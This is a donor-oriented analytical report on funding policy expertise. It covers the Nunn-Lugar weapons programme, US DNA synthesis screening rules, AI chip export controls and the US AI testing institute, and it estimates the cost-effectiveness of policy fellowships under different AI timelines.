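The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, began a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983. Carnegie Corporation (2012) says the programme aimed to fill gaps in knowledge about the US–Soviet relationship and revive the study of international security. In 1989, the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution $5 million over five years. According to *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a case study on Open Philanthropy's website, John Steinbruner at Brookings, Ash Carter at Harvard and William Perry at Stanford worked out with this support how the two superpowers could cooperate to secure their weapons.

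In autumn 1991, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin tried to add aid for the Soviet Union to the annual defence bill. The White House gave them little support and many in Congress saw the plan as foreign aid, so they withdrew it on 13 November. Six days later, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, arranged for Carter to brief Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. Carter repeated the briefing to 16 senators on 21 November. Within days, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend $500 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had experienced.

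The effect of Carter's briefing is hard to isolate because other things changed in the same few weeks. Lugar, a Republican, joined Nunn, a Democrat, and the new bill focused more on weapons than on general aid. Four Soviet officials and analysts, including the deputy minister for atomic energy, also came to Washington before the briefing to ask for help. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as quickly. Most of his sources are the foundations and people who took part, who may remember their own role as larger than it was.

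Speed mattered because Congress was about to leave for the year, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December, two weeks after President George H. W. Bush signed the law. The grants probably deserve credit for getting a better-informed bill passed some months sooner. They don't deserve credit for every warhead the programme later dealt with, because Congress might well have acted in 1992 anyway.

Carter soon joined the Clinton administration as the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the programme, and Perry became secretary of defense. Research grants had supported two people who later ran the policy they had proposed, which is close to what today's donors hope for. But both men were already senior academics with years of contacts in Washington, so their careers are a poor guide to what a first-time fellow will do.

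#### What happened to the weapons

By December 2009, the programme had dealt with:

- 7,514 nuclear warheads
- 768 intercontinental ballistic missiles and 651 submarine-launched ones
- 155 bombers and 32 nuclear submarines
- 960 metric tons of chemical weapons

The 7,514 warheads equal about 28% of the 27,000 the Soviet Union had in 1991. Lugar described them as dismantled or eliminated. Jane Wales, who worked at Carnegie at the time, described contractors removing warheads from missiles and taking the warheads to secure sites in Russia, so some may have gone into storage first. Guarded storage still makes a warhead much harder to steal or launch.

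The clearest reduction in risk probably came from having fewer nuclear states. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus held the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals. All three gave them up, and American money helped pay for the work. They might have done so anyway under pressure from Washington and Moscow, and Russia would have retired some old missiles without help. Nobody can measure the size of the programme's effect, but it is hard to think of a plausible way in which it made nuclear catastrophe more likely overall.

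### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a company and receive the physical molecule by post. Someone could use the same service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. Screening is meant to prevent this. The supplier compares each order with known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is before filling a suspicious order.

The US government first published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI went further, because officials worried that AI would make it easier to design biological weapons. Under that order, the White House science office (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. The framework told researchers with federal life sciences funding to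 buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened, but it let suppliers vouch for their own screening. The advocacy group ARI argued in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that this left dangerous gaps, and that independent assessors should audit suppliers and make realistic attempts to get past their screening.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The framework remained the country's main policy on DNA screening until its replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

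#### Who paid for the expertise

This policy is harder to trace to particular grants than in the nuclear case. Open Philanthropy has funded biosecurity work at Johns Hopkins University and at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that Nunn co-founded, and both have pressed for better screening. It also funded RAND. According to the Washington Examiner, RAND's head, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". This was presumably Biden's AI order. His remark is evidence that officials used RAND's work, but he was describing his own organisation's influence and didn't say which parts of the order it had affected.

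Coefficient Giving (2026) expects to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity this year, but some kind of DNA screening policy might have appeared without philanthropy because it had so much support from industry. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make DNA signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The foundation helped to organise the letter.

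#### What the new policy adds

The 2026 policy is stronger than the one it replaced. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also send test orders to find weaknesses. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the laboratory, must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

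Repeal therefore led to a better rule, although it came late and won't take full effect until October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

The same article includes several criticisms of the policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that someone could order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that biologists can alter DNA without synthesising it, and that the policy doesn't apply to the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy also gives NIST a great deal of work without guaranteed funding.

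The largest gap is that the policy applies only to people who receive federal research funding. A supplier with both public and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, similarly complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a provider that skips screening may win the order. He may be right even though his company would benefit from a rule that imposed the same costs on its competitors.

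This gap is more serious than its share of sales suggests. If suppliers with 90% of the market screen carefully, a well-informed attacker can still buy from the other 10%. The policy helps against people who don't know which suppliers screen, and against people who misuse a federally funded laboratory, but it does much less against a patient attacker with private money.

Congress could close the gap within the United States. Senator Tom Cotton's bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own version, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*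 that American rules might also spread, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers.

The argument that the screening rule lowers risk is so far based on how screening works, not on any measured effect. It is a fairly good argument because the rule makes one route to a weapon harder and has few obvious ways of making anything worse.

### Export controls on AI chips

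Companies need large numbers of specialised chips to train the most advanced AI models, and American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design the best chips. The United States requires a licence to sell them to China. Supporters of this rule hope it will slow China's military use of AI and preserve a lead that would give American developers time to make their systems safe.

Policy talent funding has some connection to these controls. In the same October 2023 meeting, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls. A Horizon fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked on "supporting export controls", according to Horizon's profile, and another studied them at the Commerce Department's export control office. But a person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about the controls and some are sceptical of them.

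#### A policy that keeps changing

The controls have changed direction several times in two years:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a wide-ranging rule on chip exports |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it won't enforce the rule |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip |
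| January 2026 | The Commerce Department replaces its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | The department tightens controls on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule |

Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the January change, and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes the November one. The newest rule deals with a loophole in controls on physical shipments that lets Chinese companies rent time on chips in other countries instead of importing them.

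Congress has tried to write its own chip export controls. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act. His office didn't answer when asked whether the fellow had worked on it. According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, the bill would have required a company seeking a licence to export advanced chips to certify that American customers had first refusal and weren't waiting for orders. The company would also have had to certify that foreign buyers got no better terms and wouldn't use the chips to compete with American firms outside the buyers' home market.

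The Senate included the act in its defence bill that October, but the House did not. Nvidia then led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that kept the act out of the final law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it. Any help the fellow gave with the act therefore produced no law in 2025.

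Banks's next attempt, the AI Overwatch Act, would block the generation of chips after the H200 from sale to China for at least 18 months. By December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the new defence bill along with the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to be trackable, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

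Expert advice may not be the main reason for this progress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive in November prompted a bipartisan push for stricter controls. Experts may still have mattered, because the bills had been in preparation for months and were ready when the politics changed.

#### The case that controls don't help

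The simplest objection to export controls is that the chips reach China anyway. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) mentions reports that smuggled and diverted American chips may be helping China's rapid progress in AI. Having to smuggle chips raises their price and limits their quantity, so the controls could still slow Chinese developers somewhat. But a modest delay is worth much less than cutting off China's supply completely, as some supporters hope to do.

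Opponents also argue that strict controls push foreign buyers towards Chinese technology. A Chinese chipmaker with guaranteed customers at home can invest more and improve faster. If its chips eventually match Nvidia's, the United States will have lost both the sales and the ability to cut off supply in an emergency. The controls would then have delayed China's progress by a few years but reduced American influence later, possibly when AI systems are more dangerous.

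Controls could also make an arms race worse. A government that thinks its rival is trying to hold it back has more reason to hurry, spend less time on safety and distrust offers of cooperation. Supporters can reply that the race would happen anyway, and that a larger American lead gives American companies room to slow down. That reply works only if the companies use the lead for safety, and they could just as easily use it to build more capable systems sooner.

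Whether the GAIN AI Act would reduce risk depends on which catastrophe a donor fears most. Its sponsors wanted American companies to get chips faster. That is helpful, or at least harmless, if the main worry is Chinese military AI. But a donor mainly worried about humans losing control of advanced AI should be uneasy about a law that moves chips from Chinese buyers to the American firms building the most capable models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that American companies aren't short of advanced chips. If he is right, the act might have had little effect on either risk.

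Chip controls are a clear example of what Muehlhauser called sign uncertainty. People who accept the same facts about chips can reasonably disagree about whether the controls raise or lower catastrophic risk. A donor can justifiably fund experts to study the question, but shouldn't count every tightening of the controls as a success.

### The government's AI testing institute

There is less doubt that the other AI policy, testing models before release, would help, since knowing what a model can do is useful on almost any view of the risks. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023 to evaluate advanced models. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but the institute survived. His administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish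 CAISI*. It has since been given another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The institute has had the kind of expertise donors want in government. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety in mid-2026, had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that people regarded its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. But no company or agency has to act on what the staff find.

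In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The institute appears to have tested one of the models days earlier, and its head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that the institute's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which advisers and business leaders close to the president made among themselves. This case fits the theory of change poorly, because the experts were already in government and had done the relevant work.

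The institute has weakened in other ways too. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. By November it had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money.

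The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none that the American one found. The American institute may have reported problems privately, so this comparison could understate its contribution. Still, the British record is the best available sign that government testing can find flaws when it has enough money and access.

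A House bill, H.R. 9363, would make the American institute permanent and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it could use more money and said it was hard to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry. More staff would ease the shortage but wouldn't give the institute any authority.

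### How long policies last

A policy has to last long enough to lower risk. President Biden's executive order on AI stood for less than 15 months, and the DNA synthesis screening framework issued under it was a year old when President Trump ordered its replacement. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted about four months before the government said it would not enforce the rule. A president can undo all three without a vote in Congress.

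Laws tend to be harder to undo. In *Persistence in Policy*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared referendum proposals that narrowly passed in American states since 1900 with ones that narrowly failed. A proposal with 51% of the vote has almost the same public support as one with 49%, so if the first is much more likely to be in force decades later, the vote itself is probably the reason. He found that narrowly passing raised the chance of a policy being in force several decades later by about 40 percentage points. He argues that people stop paying attention after the vote, so few campaign to reverse the result.

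If the same holds for federal laws on AI and biosecurity, helping a bill pass could have effects for decades. That is very uncertain, because chip exports and AI are much more likely to stay in the news than most subjects of state referendums, and AI may change so fast that old rules stop making sense. Persistence could also do harm if chip controls turn out to increase risk, because a statute would make the mistake harder to correct. The DNA policy partly addresses this problem by requiring a review at least every four years.

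Passing a law isn't enough to keep a programme running. The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force, but the office has no funding. The Nunn-Lugar programme had both a statute and decades of funding, yet Russia let the original agreement behind it expire in 2013. By then, the programme had destroyed missiles and submarines, and no later government could reverse that with an order. DNA screening, by contrast, protects people only while it continues.

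Donors with short timelines may reasonably care less about whether a policy lasts. Suppose an executive order takes effect now but has a 25% chance of being withdrawn at the end of each year, while an equally strong law takes three years to pass and then stays in force. Over the next five years, the order gives about three years of protection on average and the law gives two. Over 30 years, the order gives only four and the law gives 27. Someone who expects the main danger within five years should prefer the order, and almost everyone else should prefer the law. Advocates can often seek both, as supporters of DNA screening are now doing.

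### Measures that can stand in for lower risk

Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so evaluators need an intermediate measure between counts of activity and catastrophes averted. The figures that agencies can collect most easily are often only loosely related to the risk.

| Policy | Easy to count | Closer to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Securing Soviet weapons | Warheads taken off missiles | Warheads and nuclear material that inspectors can account for |
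| DNA screening | Suppliers on the approved list | Share of disguised test orders that suppliers catch |
| Chip controls | Licence applications refused | Computing power that restricted developers can actually use |
| AI testing institute | Models tested | Serious flaws that developers fixed because of a test |

DNA screening has the best prospects of being measured well, because NIST can test suppliers itself. It could place realistic orders for harmless sequences that resemble dangerous ones, split some of them between suppliers, and repeat this each year. The test should include suppliers outside the federal policy, since an attacker would look for the weakest one. It should also include sequences redesigned by AI, which Gammack warns can keep a dangerous function while looking unlike anything in a database of known threats. If suppliers caught a larger share of the test orders over time,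 that would be good evidence that the policy was making dangerous DNA harder to buy, though attackers might still have other routes.

To judge the testing institute's effect, evaluators could ask developers what they changed after receiving its results and whether their own staff had already found the problems. A test adds little if it finds a flaw the developer was about to fix. Developers might answer in confidence, but outsiders can't check their answers while the institute's assessments remain unpublished.

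Chip controls are the most difficult policy to assess. An estimate of the computing power available to Chinese developers would have to include legal purchases, smuggled chips, rented access abroad and chips made in China. Even a perfect estimate would not show whether the controls lower catastrophic risk. If that computing power fell by half, supporters would say the controls had slowed a dangerous competitor, while opponents would say China now had more reason to build its own chips and less reason to cooperate.

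## Estimating the value of a funded placement

A funder who accepts that each step from grant to lower risk can happen still has to decide whether a fellow is worth the money. One way is to estimate a number for each step, multiply the estimates and divide the cost by the product. Most of the estimates are guesses, but writing them down shows which ones affect the answer most.

### The formula

The expected fall in the probability of a catastrophe from funding one fellow is A × S × I × R:

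- A is additionality, as a share of the fellow's policy career.
- S is the number of years the fellow spends in posts that bear on the risk.
- I is how much each of those years raises the chance that the government adopts a relevant policy or carries it out well.
- R is how far the probability of catastrophe falls if the government does so.

An I of 0.001 means that a year of the fellow's work raises the chance of a good law from, say, 30% to 30.1%. If the fellow works on several policies, the funder adds up I × R for each. Funders usually express the result as the cost of reducing risk by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points.

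Donors can easily count the same success twice. If a law needed both a fellow in the Senate and a think tank's research, a donor who gives each grant full credit will think the money bought twice the reduction in risk that it did. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an analysis commissioned by the donor adviser SoGive, suggests roughly correcting for this by reducing each estimate in proportion to the number of people the success needed.

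### A worked example

Every input in this table except the cost is invented. The cost is the average for Open Philanthropy's 2022 cohort.

| Input | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per fellow | $191,329 | $191,329 | Published grant total for 15 fellows |
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | Interviews with fellows |
| S | 5 years | 5 years | Retention figures that include think tanks |
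| I | 0.001 | 0.0001 | Studies of other staff and advisers |
| R | 0.001 | 0.001 | Judgement only |
| Fall in risk per fellow | 1.5 in a million | 0.05 in a million | |
| Cost per basis point | $12.8 million | $383 million | |

Removing one basis point of risk would take 67 fellows on the optimistic inputs and 2,000 on the pessimistic ones. The cost of a fellowship affects the estimate much less than these inputs do. At the $251,000 per fellow that Horizon's later spending suggests, the optimistic cost of removing one basis point rises only to $16.7 million.

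The evidence is weaker for the later terms in the estimate. Without a comparison against rejected applicants, A could plausibly be 0.1 or 0.5, and some of the five years may be spent at a think tank. The value of I is based on studies of people in other roles, and the value of R is not based on any measurement.

A funder who can't estimate an input can instead solve for the value it must have to justify the grant. For example, if the funder is willing to pay $26.7 million per basis point and accepts the optimistic values of A, S and R, a year of a fellow's work has to raise the chance of a good policy by at least one in 2,100. People who have worked in a Senate office can more sensibly debate whether that is realistic than whether a final figure in dollars per basis point is.

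### What donors would pay for a basis point

Whether $12.8 million is a good price depends on what else the money could buy. A common reference point is *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a question that a user called Linch posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Linch was comfortable paying about $100 million for a basis point if the estimate was solid, leaned towards paying $300 million if the grant couldn't wait, and leaned against funding at $1 billion.

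Linch derived these figures by taking a project that people had recently become willing to fund without much new information, working backwards to the price this implied, and then adjusting it. The benchmark therefore partly reflects what funders were already willing to pay for, and it was not derived from evidence about risk. In 2022 Linch called the numbers off-the-cuff, worried that others would base large decisions on them, and thought there were more reasons to raise them than to lower them.

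*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* sets a lower threshold by dividing the money available by the total risk. It assumes that donors worried about existential risk have $3 billion to $15 billion, and that the total risk is 7% to 30%. If they spent everything and removed the whole risk, they would pay about $5.4 million per basis point. A grant that costs less than this per basis point is worth funding eagerly.

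The same analysis estimates the cost of lowering existential risk by one basis point through technical AI safety research. Its median estimate is $26.7 million, assuming that 300 to 10,000 people have worked in the field for three to seven years each and have together lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. It also sets a ceiling of about $3 billion per basis point, based on a hypothetical project that employs up to 100 million people for up to 50 years to turn certain extinction into certain survival. A grant that costs more than that per basis point is probably grossly inefficient.

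| Benchmark per basis point | Meaning | Fellow at $12.8 million | Fellow at $383 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.4 million | Fund eagerly below this | Too expensive | Too expensive |
| $26.7 million | Median for AI safety research | Good enough | Too expensive |
| $100 million | Fund if the estimate is solid | Good enough | Too expensive |
| $300 million | Lean towards funding if urgent | Good enough | Too expensive |
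| $1 billion | Lean against funding | Good enough | Good enough |
| $3 billion | Reject above this | Good enough | Good enough |

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy has mentioned a much higher figure of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Replies to Linch's question explain that this was a deliberately cautious estimate for research into faster responses to new pathogens. It was meant to check whether such work could compete with global health grants, so it is far too lenient a bar for choosing between two ways of reducing catastrophic risk.

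A basis point can be worth far more than a donor should pay for it. A 0.01% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. At $5,000 each, roughly what the best global health charities need to save a life, preventing that loss is worth $4 billion. But no donor should pay that much if the same reduction in risk is available elsewhere for $27 million. The *Thresholds* analysis compares this with a pair of headphones that its author valued at $6,000 or more, when excellent ones cost less than $500.

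These benchmarks also cover only existential risk, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of much of humanity's potential, while fellowships are meant to prevent a broader range of global catastrophes. If only one in ten of the catastrophes a policy prevented would have been existential, the optimistic cost estimate for a fellow rises to $128 million per basis point of existential risk reduced and no longer meets the $100 million benchmark.

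### Published estimates for policy careers

Founders Pledge recommends Horizon without publishing a cost-effectiveness figure. The closest equivalent for a policy career is *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It estimates how much British government spending an Oxford graduate in philosophy, politics and economics could expect to influence by trying to become a politician.

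80,000 Hours started with the 2013 budget of £720 billion. It estimated that policy determines half of how the money is spent, and that politicians have an eighth of the influence over policy. By its estimate, graduates of the Oxford course have about a sixth of politicians' influence, and one able and determined graduate has a fiftieth of that. Multiplying the budget by these fractions gives £150 million.

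It then cut this by 50% to 95%, because politicians need allies and much of their influence is slow and indirect. That leaves £7.5 million to £75 million, which 80,000 Hours says could be off by a factor of ten or more. The low end applies to people with narrow or unusual aims, so it fits someone who enters government to prevent an engineered pandemic better than someone who wants a larger welfare state.

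The result is in pounds of spending, so it can't be compared with a cost per basis point, but the method could help estimate I. If all the AI advisers in Washington together raise the chance of a useful law by 10 percentage points a year, and there are 500 of them sharing the credit equally, each has an I of 0.0002, which is nearer the pessimistic input than the optimistic one. Both numbers are again invented, but a whole profession's effect is easier to judge than one aide's effect on one bill.

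80,000 Hours' current career review, *AI policy in the US government*, recommends the path to people who suit it but gives no numerical estimate of its value. Its main reason for thinking that junior staff can make a big difference is that decision-makers often defer to experts. This is plausible, but deference varies a great deal between offices, which an average would hide.

### Why averages can mislead

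A funder who thinks the optimistic estimate of $12.8 million and the pessimistic estimate of $383 million are equally likely should average the reductions in risk, which gives 0.775 in a million per fellow, and then divide the cost by that average to get $24.7 million. Averaging the two dollar figures instead gives $198 million, which is too high because it understates how much a small chance of a large effect improves the estimate.

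The estimate for AI safety research has the same problem on a larger scale. Its median is $26.7 million per basis point, but its mean is about $94 billion, because the research achieves almost nothing in some of the modelled cases. Averaging the reduction per dollar and then inverting it gives about $7.4 million per basis point. This figure is the most relevant for a donor who wants the largest expected reduction, and it makes AI safety research look more cost-effective than a fellow in the optimistic case.

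Fellows also differ in their value of I. Suppose that 99 out of 100 have an I of 0.0001, the pessimistic input, while one runs the office that writes a crucial rule and has an I of 0.09. The average is then about 0.001, which is the optimistic input, even though it is far too high for 99 of the fellows.

The exceptional fellow may also be the one who needed the grant least, because they were already as well connected as Ash Carter was. Suppose that A is 0.3 for the 99 ordinary fellows but 0.05 for the exceptional one. Multiplying the average A by the average I still gives a cost of about $13 million per basis point, but calculating each fellow's effect separately and adding them up gives $51 million. A funder who expects most of the value to come from a few people therefore needs to know the additionality of those few.

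#### The hits-based argument

Open Philanthropy embraced this kind of unevenness. Holden Karnofsky, who then approved its grants together with Cari Tuna, wrote in a 2016 essay for the organization that it was willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He called this "hits-based" giving because a few enormous successes would make up for all the failures.

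His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. He also argued that donors are better suited to this kind of risk than governments or companies, because they don't have to satisfy voters or make a profit. Policy careers carry a similar risk. According to 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy*, such a career has a significant chance of achieving little, but is valuable overall because progress could matter so much.

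A bad hits-based programme looks much like a good one for years, since most of the grants fail in both. Karnofsky acknowledged that his examples might suffer from survivorship bias, though he thought the list of prominent philanthropists they came from was short. He also wrote that policy work is inherently hard to test and that Open Philanthropy did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. These points are reasonable, but together they leave an outsider with little to check. *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed a study to answer the question in its title, and its author offered $1,500 for the work.

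Coefficient Giving now gives critics more information. According to its page *Hits-Based Giving*, staff forecast each grant's odds of success, track those forecasts, and don't fund a project if they aren't sure what success would look like. Coefficient Giving admits there that its staff's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. It also lists disappointments, including its support for pandemic preparedness advocacy after COVID-19, when most of the proposed government funding was never approved.

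A funder can test a claim about hits if it defines a hit and states the expected rate in advance. A hit could be a law or rule that a fellow changed in an important way, as shown by dated drafts. Suppose the funder expects one in 20 fellows to be a hit. If Horizon's first 80 fellows produced none, the funder should drop the claim, because a one-in-20 rate would give that result less than 2% of the time. If the expected rate is one in 100, 80 fellows would produce no hits 45% of the time. It would take about 300 fellows without a hit to cast serious doubt on that rate, and at 35 fellows a year Horizon would reach that number in about six years.

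### Adding a term for harm

The basic formula gives a negative answer only if R is negative, but fellows can make things worse. A fuller version is A × S × (I × R − J × H) − B, where J is how much each year of a fellow's work raises the chance of a harmful policy, H is how much that policy would raise the probability of catastrophe, and B is the increase in risk from any backlash against the programme.

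80,000 Hours describes several ways an official could accidentally do harm. Officials could tie AI safety to a single political camp, making it easier for opponents to dismiss, or give the impression that the government has the risks under control when it doesn't. They might also suppress an extremely beneficial technology, though the estimate would need a separate term for that loss unless the technology would itself have prevented a catastrophe. All of these mistakes would be harder to correct than an error in a think tank report.

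If a fellow is half as likely to help pass a harmful policy as a good one, and each would change the risk by the same amount, the fellow's net effect halves. With the optimistic inputs, the cost per basis point then doubles to $25.5 million.

Backlash over donor-funded staff can do damage even if every fellow would have entered government anyway, so B is not multiplied by A. Suppose a programme of 100 fellows has a 20% chance of a scandal that would lower the chance of a good law by 10 percentage points. If that law would cut the risk by 0.001, the expected harm is 0.2 in a million per fellow, and the cost rises from $25.5 million to $34.8 million. On the pessimistic inputs, the benefit per fellow is only 0.05 in a million, so the same chance of a scandal would make the programme increase risk on balance.

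Coefficient Giving often compares the best plausible outcome of a grant with the worst. This is quick and identifies the obvious disasters, but a funder still has to estimate how likely the worst case is.

### What short timelines do to the estimate

The calculations so far give a year of influence in 2036 the same weight as one in 2027. That makes little sense if the decisive choices about AI may have been made by 2036. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that for many purposes plans should produce results before AI transforms society, because those that take longer will probably face serious disruption. tlevin's *Timelines to what* (2026) goes further and argues that people should ask how long they can still shape the outcome, instead of when AI will reach a particular level of ability. The two dates could be years apart, since a government might settle the important rules before the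 most capable systems exist, or still be able to change them afterwards.

To account for this, the funder can replace S in the formula with a weighted sum. For each year, the funder multiplies the person's likely influence by the chance that the decisive choices have not yet been made, then adds the results for all the years.

#### A junior fellow and an experienced official

According to Binghamton University's calendar, a junior Horizon fellow selected in late 2026 who serves two terms at a think tank would start a first government job in mid-2028 at the earliest, and that job would probably not be a powerful one. 80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step because it usually takes so long to reach a senior post. An experienced official on Horizon's Rapid Response programme could start almost immediately.

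The table uses invented figures to compare a junior fellow with an experienced official, whose influence in one year is set at 1. It assumes that the official starts at the beginning of 2027 and leaves after two years, when a new president takes office. The fellow's figures allow for the chance that the fellow leaves government or never gets in.

| Year | Official's influence | Junior fellow's influence | Choices still ahead, fast | Choices still ahead, slow |
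|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2028 | 1 | 0.1 | 60% | 97% |
| 2029–31 | 0 | 0.2 a year | 36%, falling to 13% | 94%, falling to 89% |
| 2032–36 | 0 | 0.5 a year | 8%, falling to 1% | 86%, falling to 76% |

Forecasts in late 2026 of when AI will match people at most intellectual work range from the next two or three years to around the middle of the century. The fast column represents the early end of that range and assumes a 40% chance each year that the window closes. The slow column assumes a 3% chance each year, which gives about even odds that the choices are still open in 2050.

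Without any weighting, the junior fellow provides 3.2 years of influence and the official provides 2. Under the fast forecast, the junior fellow provides only 0.29 years and the official provides 1.6. Under the slow forecast, the junior fellow provides 2.7 years and the official provides just under 2.

Accounting for cost changes the comparison. A year of pay and stipends for a junior fellow costs about $98,000 before relocation and training, while two years of base pay for a senior Rapid Response fellow cost at least $500,000. Under the fast forecast, the cost per weighted year of influence is similar, at about $337,000 for the junior fellow and $313,000 for the senior fellow. Under the slow forecast, it is about $37,000 for the junior fellow and $254,000 for the senior fellow. Funding experienced officials may also have lower additionality, since some would return to government anyway.

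So a donor who expects fast progress should prefer officials mainly because time is short, not because officials are cheaper. A donor with plenty of money and only two years to use it would get 1.6 years of influence from placing one official, compared with 0.29 from one junior fellow. Even over two years, a small donor may do about as well with junior fellows if their influence grows as quickly as the table assumes.

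#### Whether early years deserve extra weight

These calculations treat a year of influence as equally useful under both forecasts. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each timeline from its "leverage", meaning how much good a given effort would do if that timeline happened. A funder should multiply the two to decide how much weight to give each timeline.

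People who favour acting on short timelines think their work has more leverage if timelines are short. A reply to *Broad Timelines* argues that fewer people are working on the problem now, that it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less, and that faster progress is riskier, so there is more danger to reduce. *Timelines to what* compares the choice to fighting a fire, where it is better to arrive immediately with a weaker hose. Its author took leave from a master's degree and probably won't go back, but notes that the degree would still be useful if timelines ending before 2029 turn out to be wrong.

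Forethought thinks this case misses important advantages of longer timelines, though it describes its work as a rough note. One advantage that follows from the table is that people trained now have time to reach senior posts if progress is slow.

The disagreement can change which person a donor should fund. For a donor who gives the fast and slow forecasts equal odds, the official provides 1.8 weighted years and the junior fellow 1.5. If a year of influence does three times as much good under the fast forecast, the official provides 3.4 and the fellow 1.8. If it does half as much good, they tie at 1.4. Funding some of each is reasonable given this uncertainty, particularly because a programme that trained nobody would have no experienced people to place in the 2030s.

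Estimates for biosecurity fellows need different weights. Engineered pandemics could remain a danger for decades whatever happens with AI, and people will have to maintain rules such as DNA screening requirements. Advances in AI may make the next few years more dangerous, but a biologist who reaches a senior post in 2035 could still have plenty of work to do.

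## How policy talent compares with other uses of the same money

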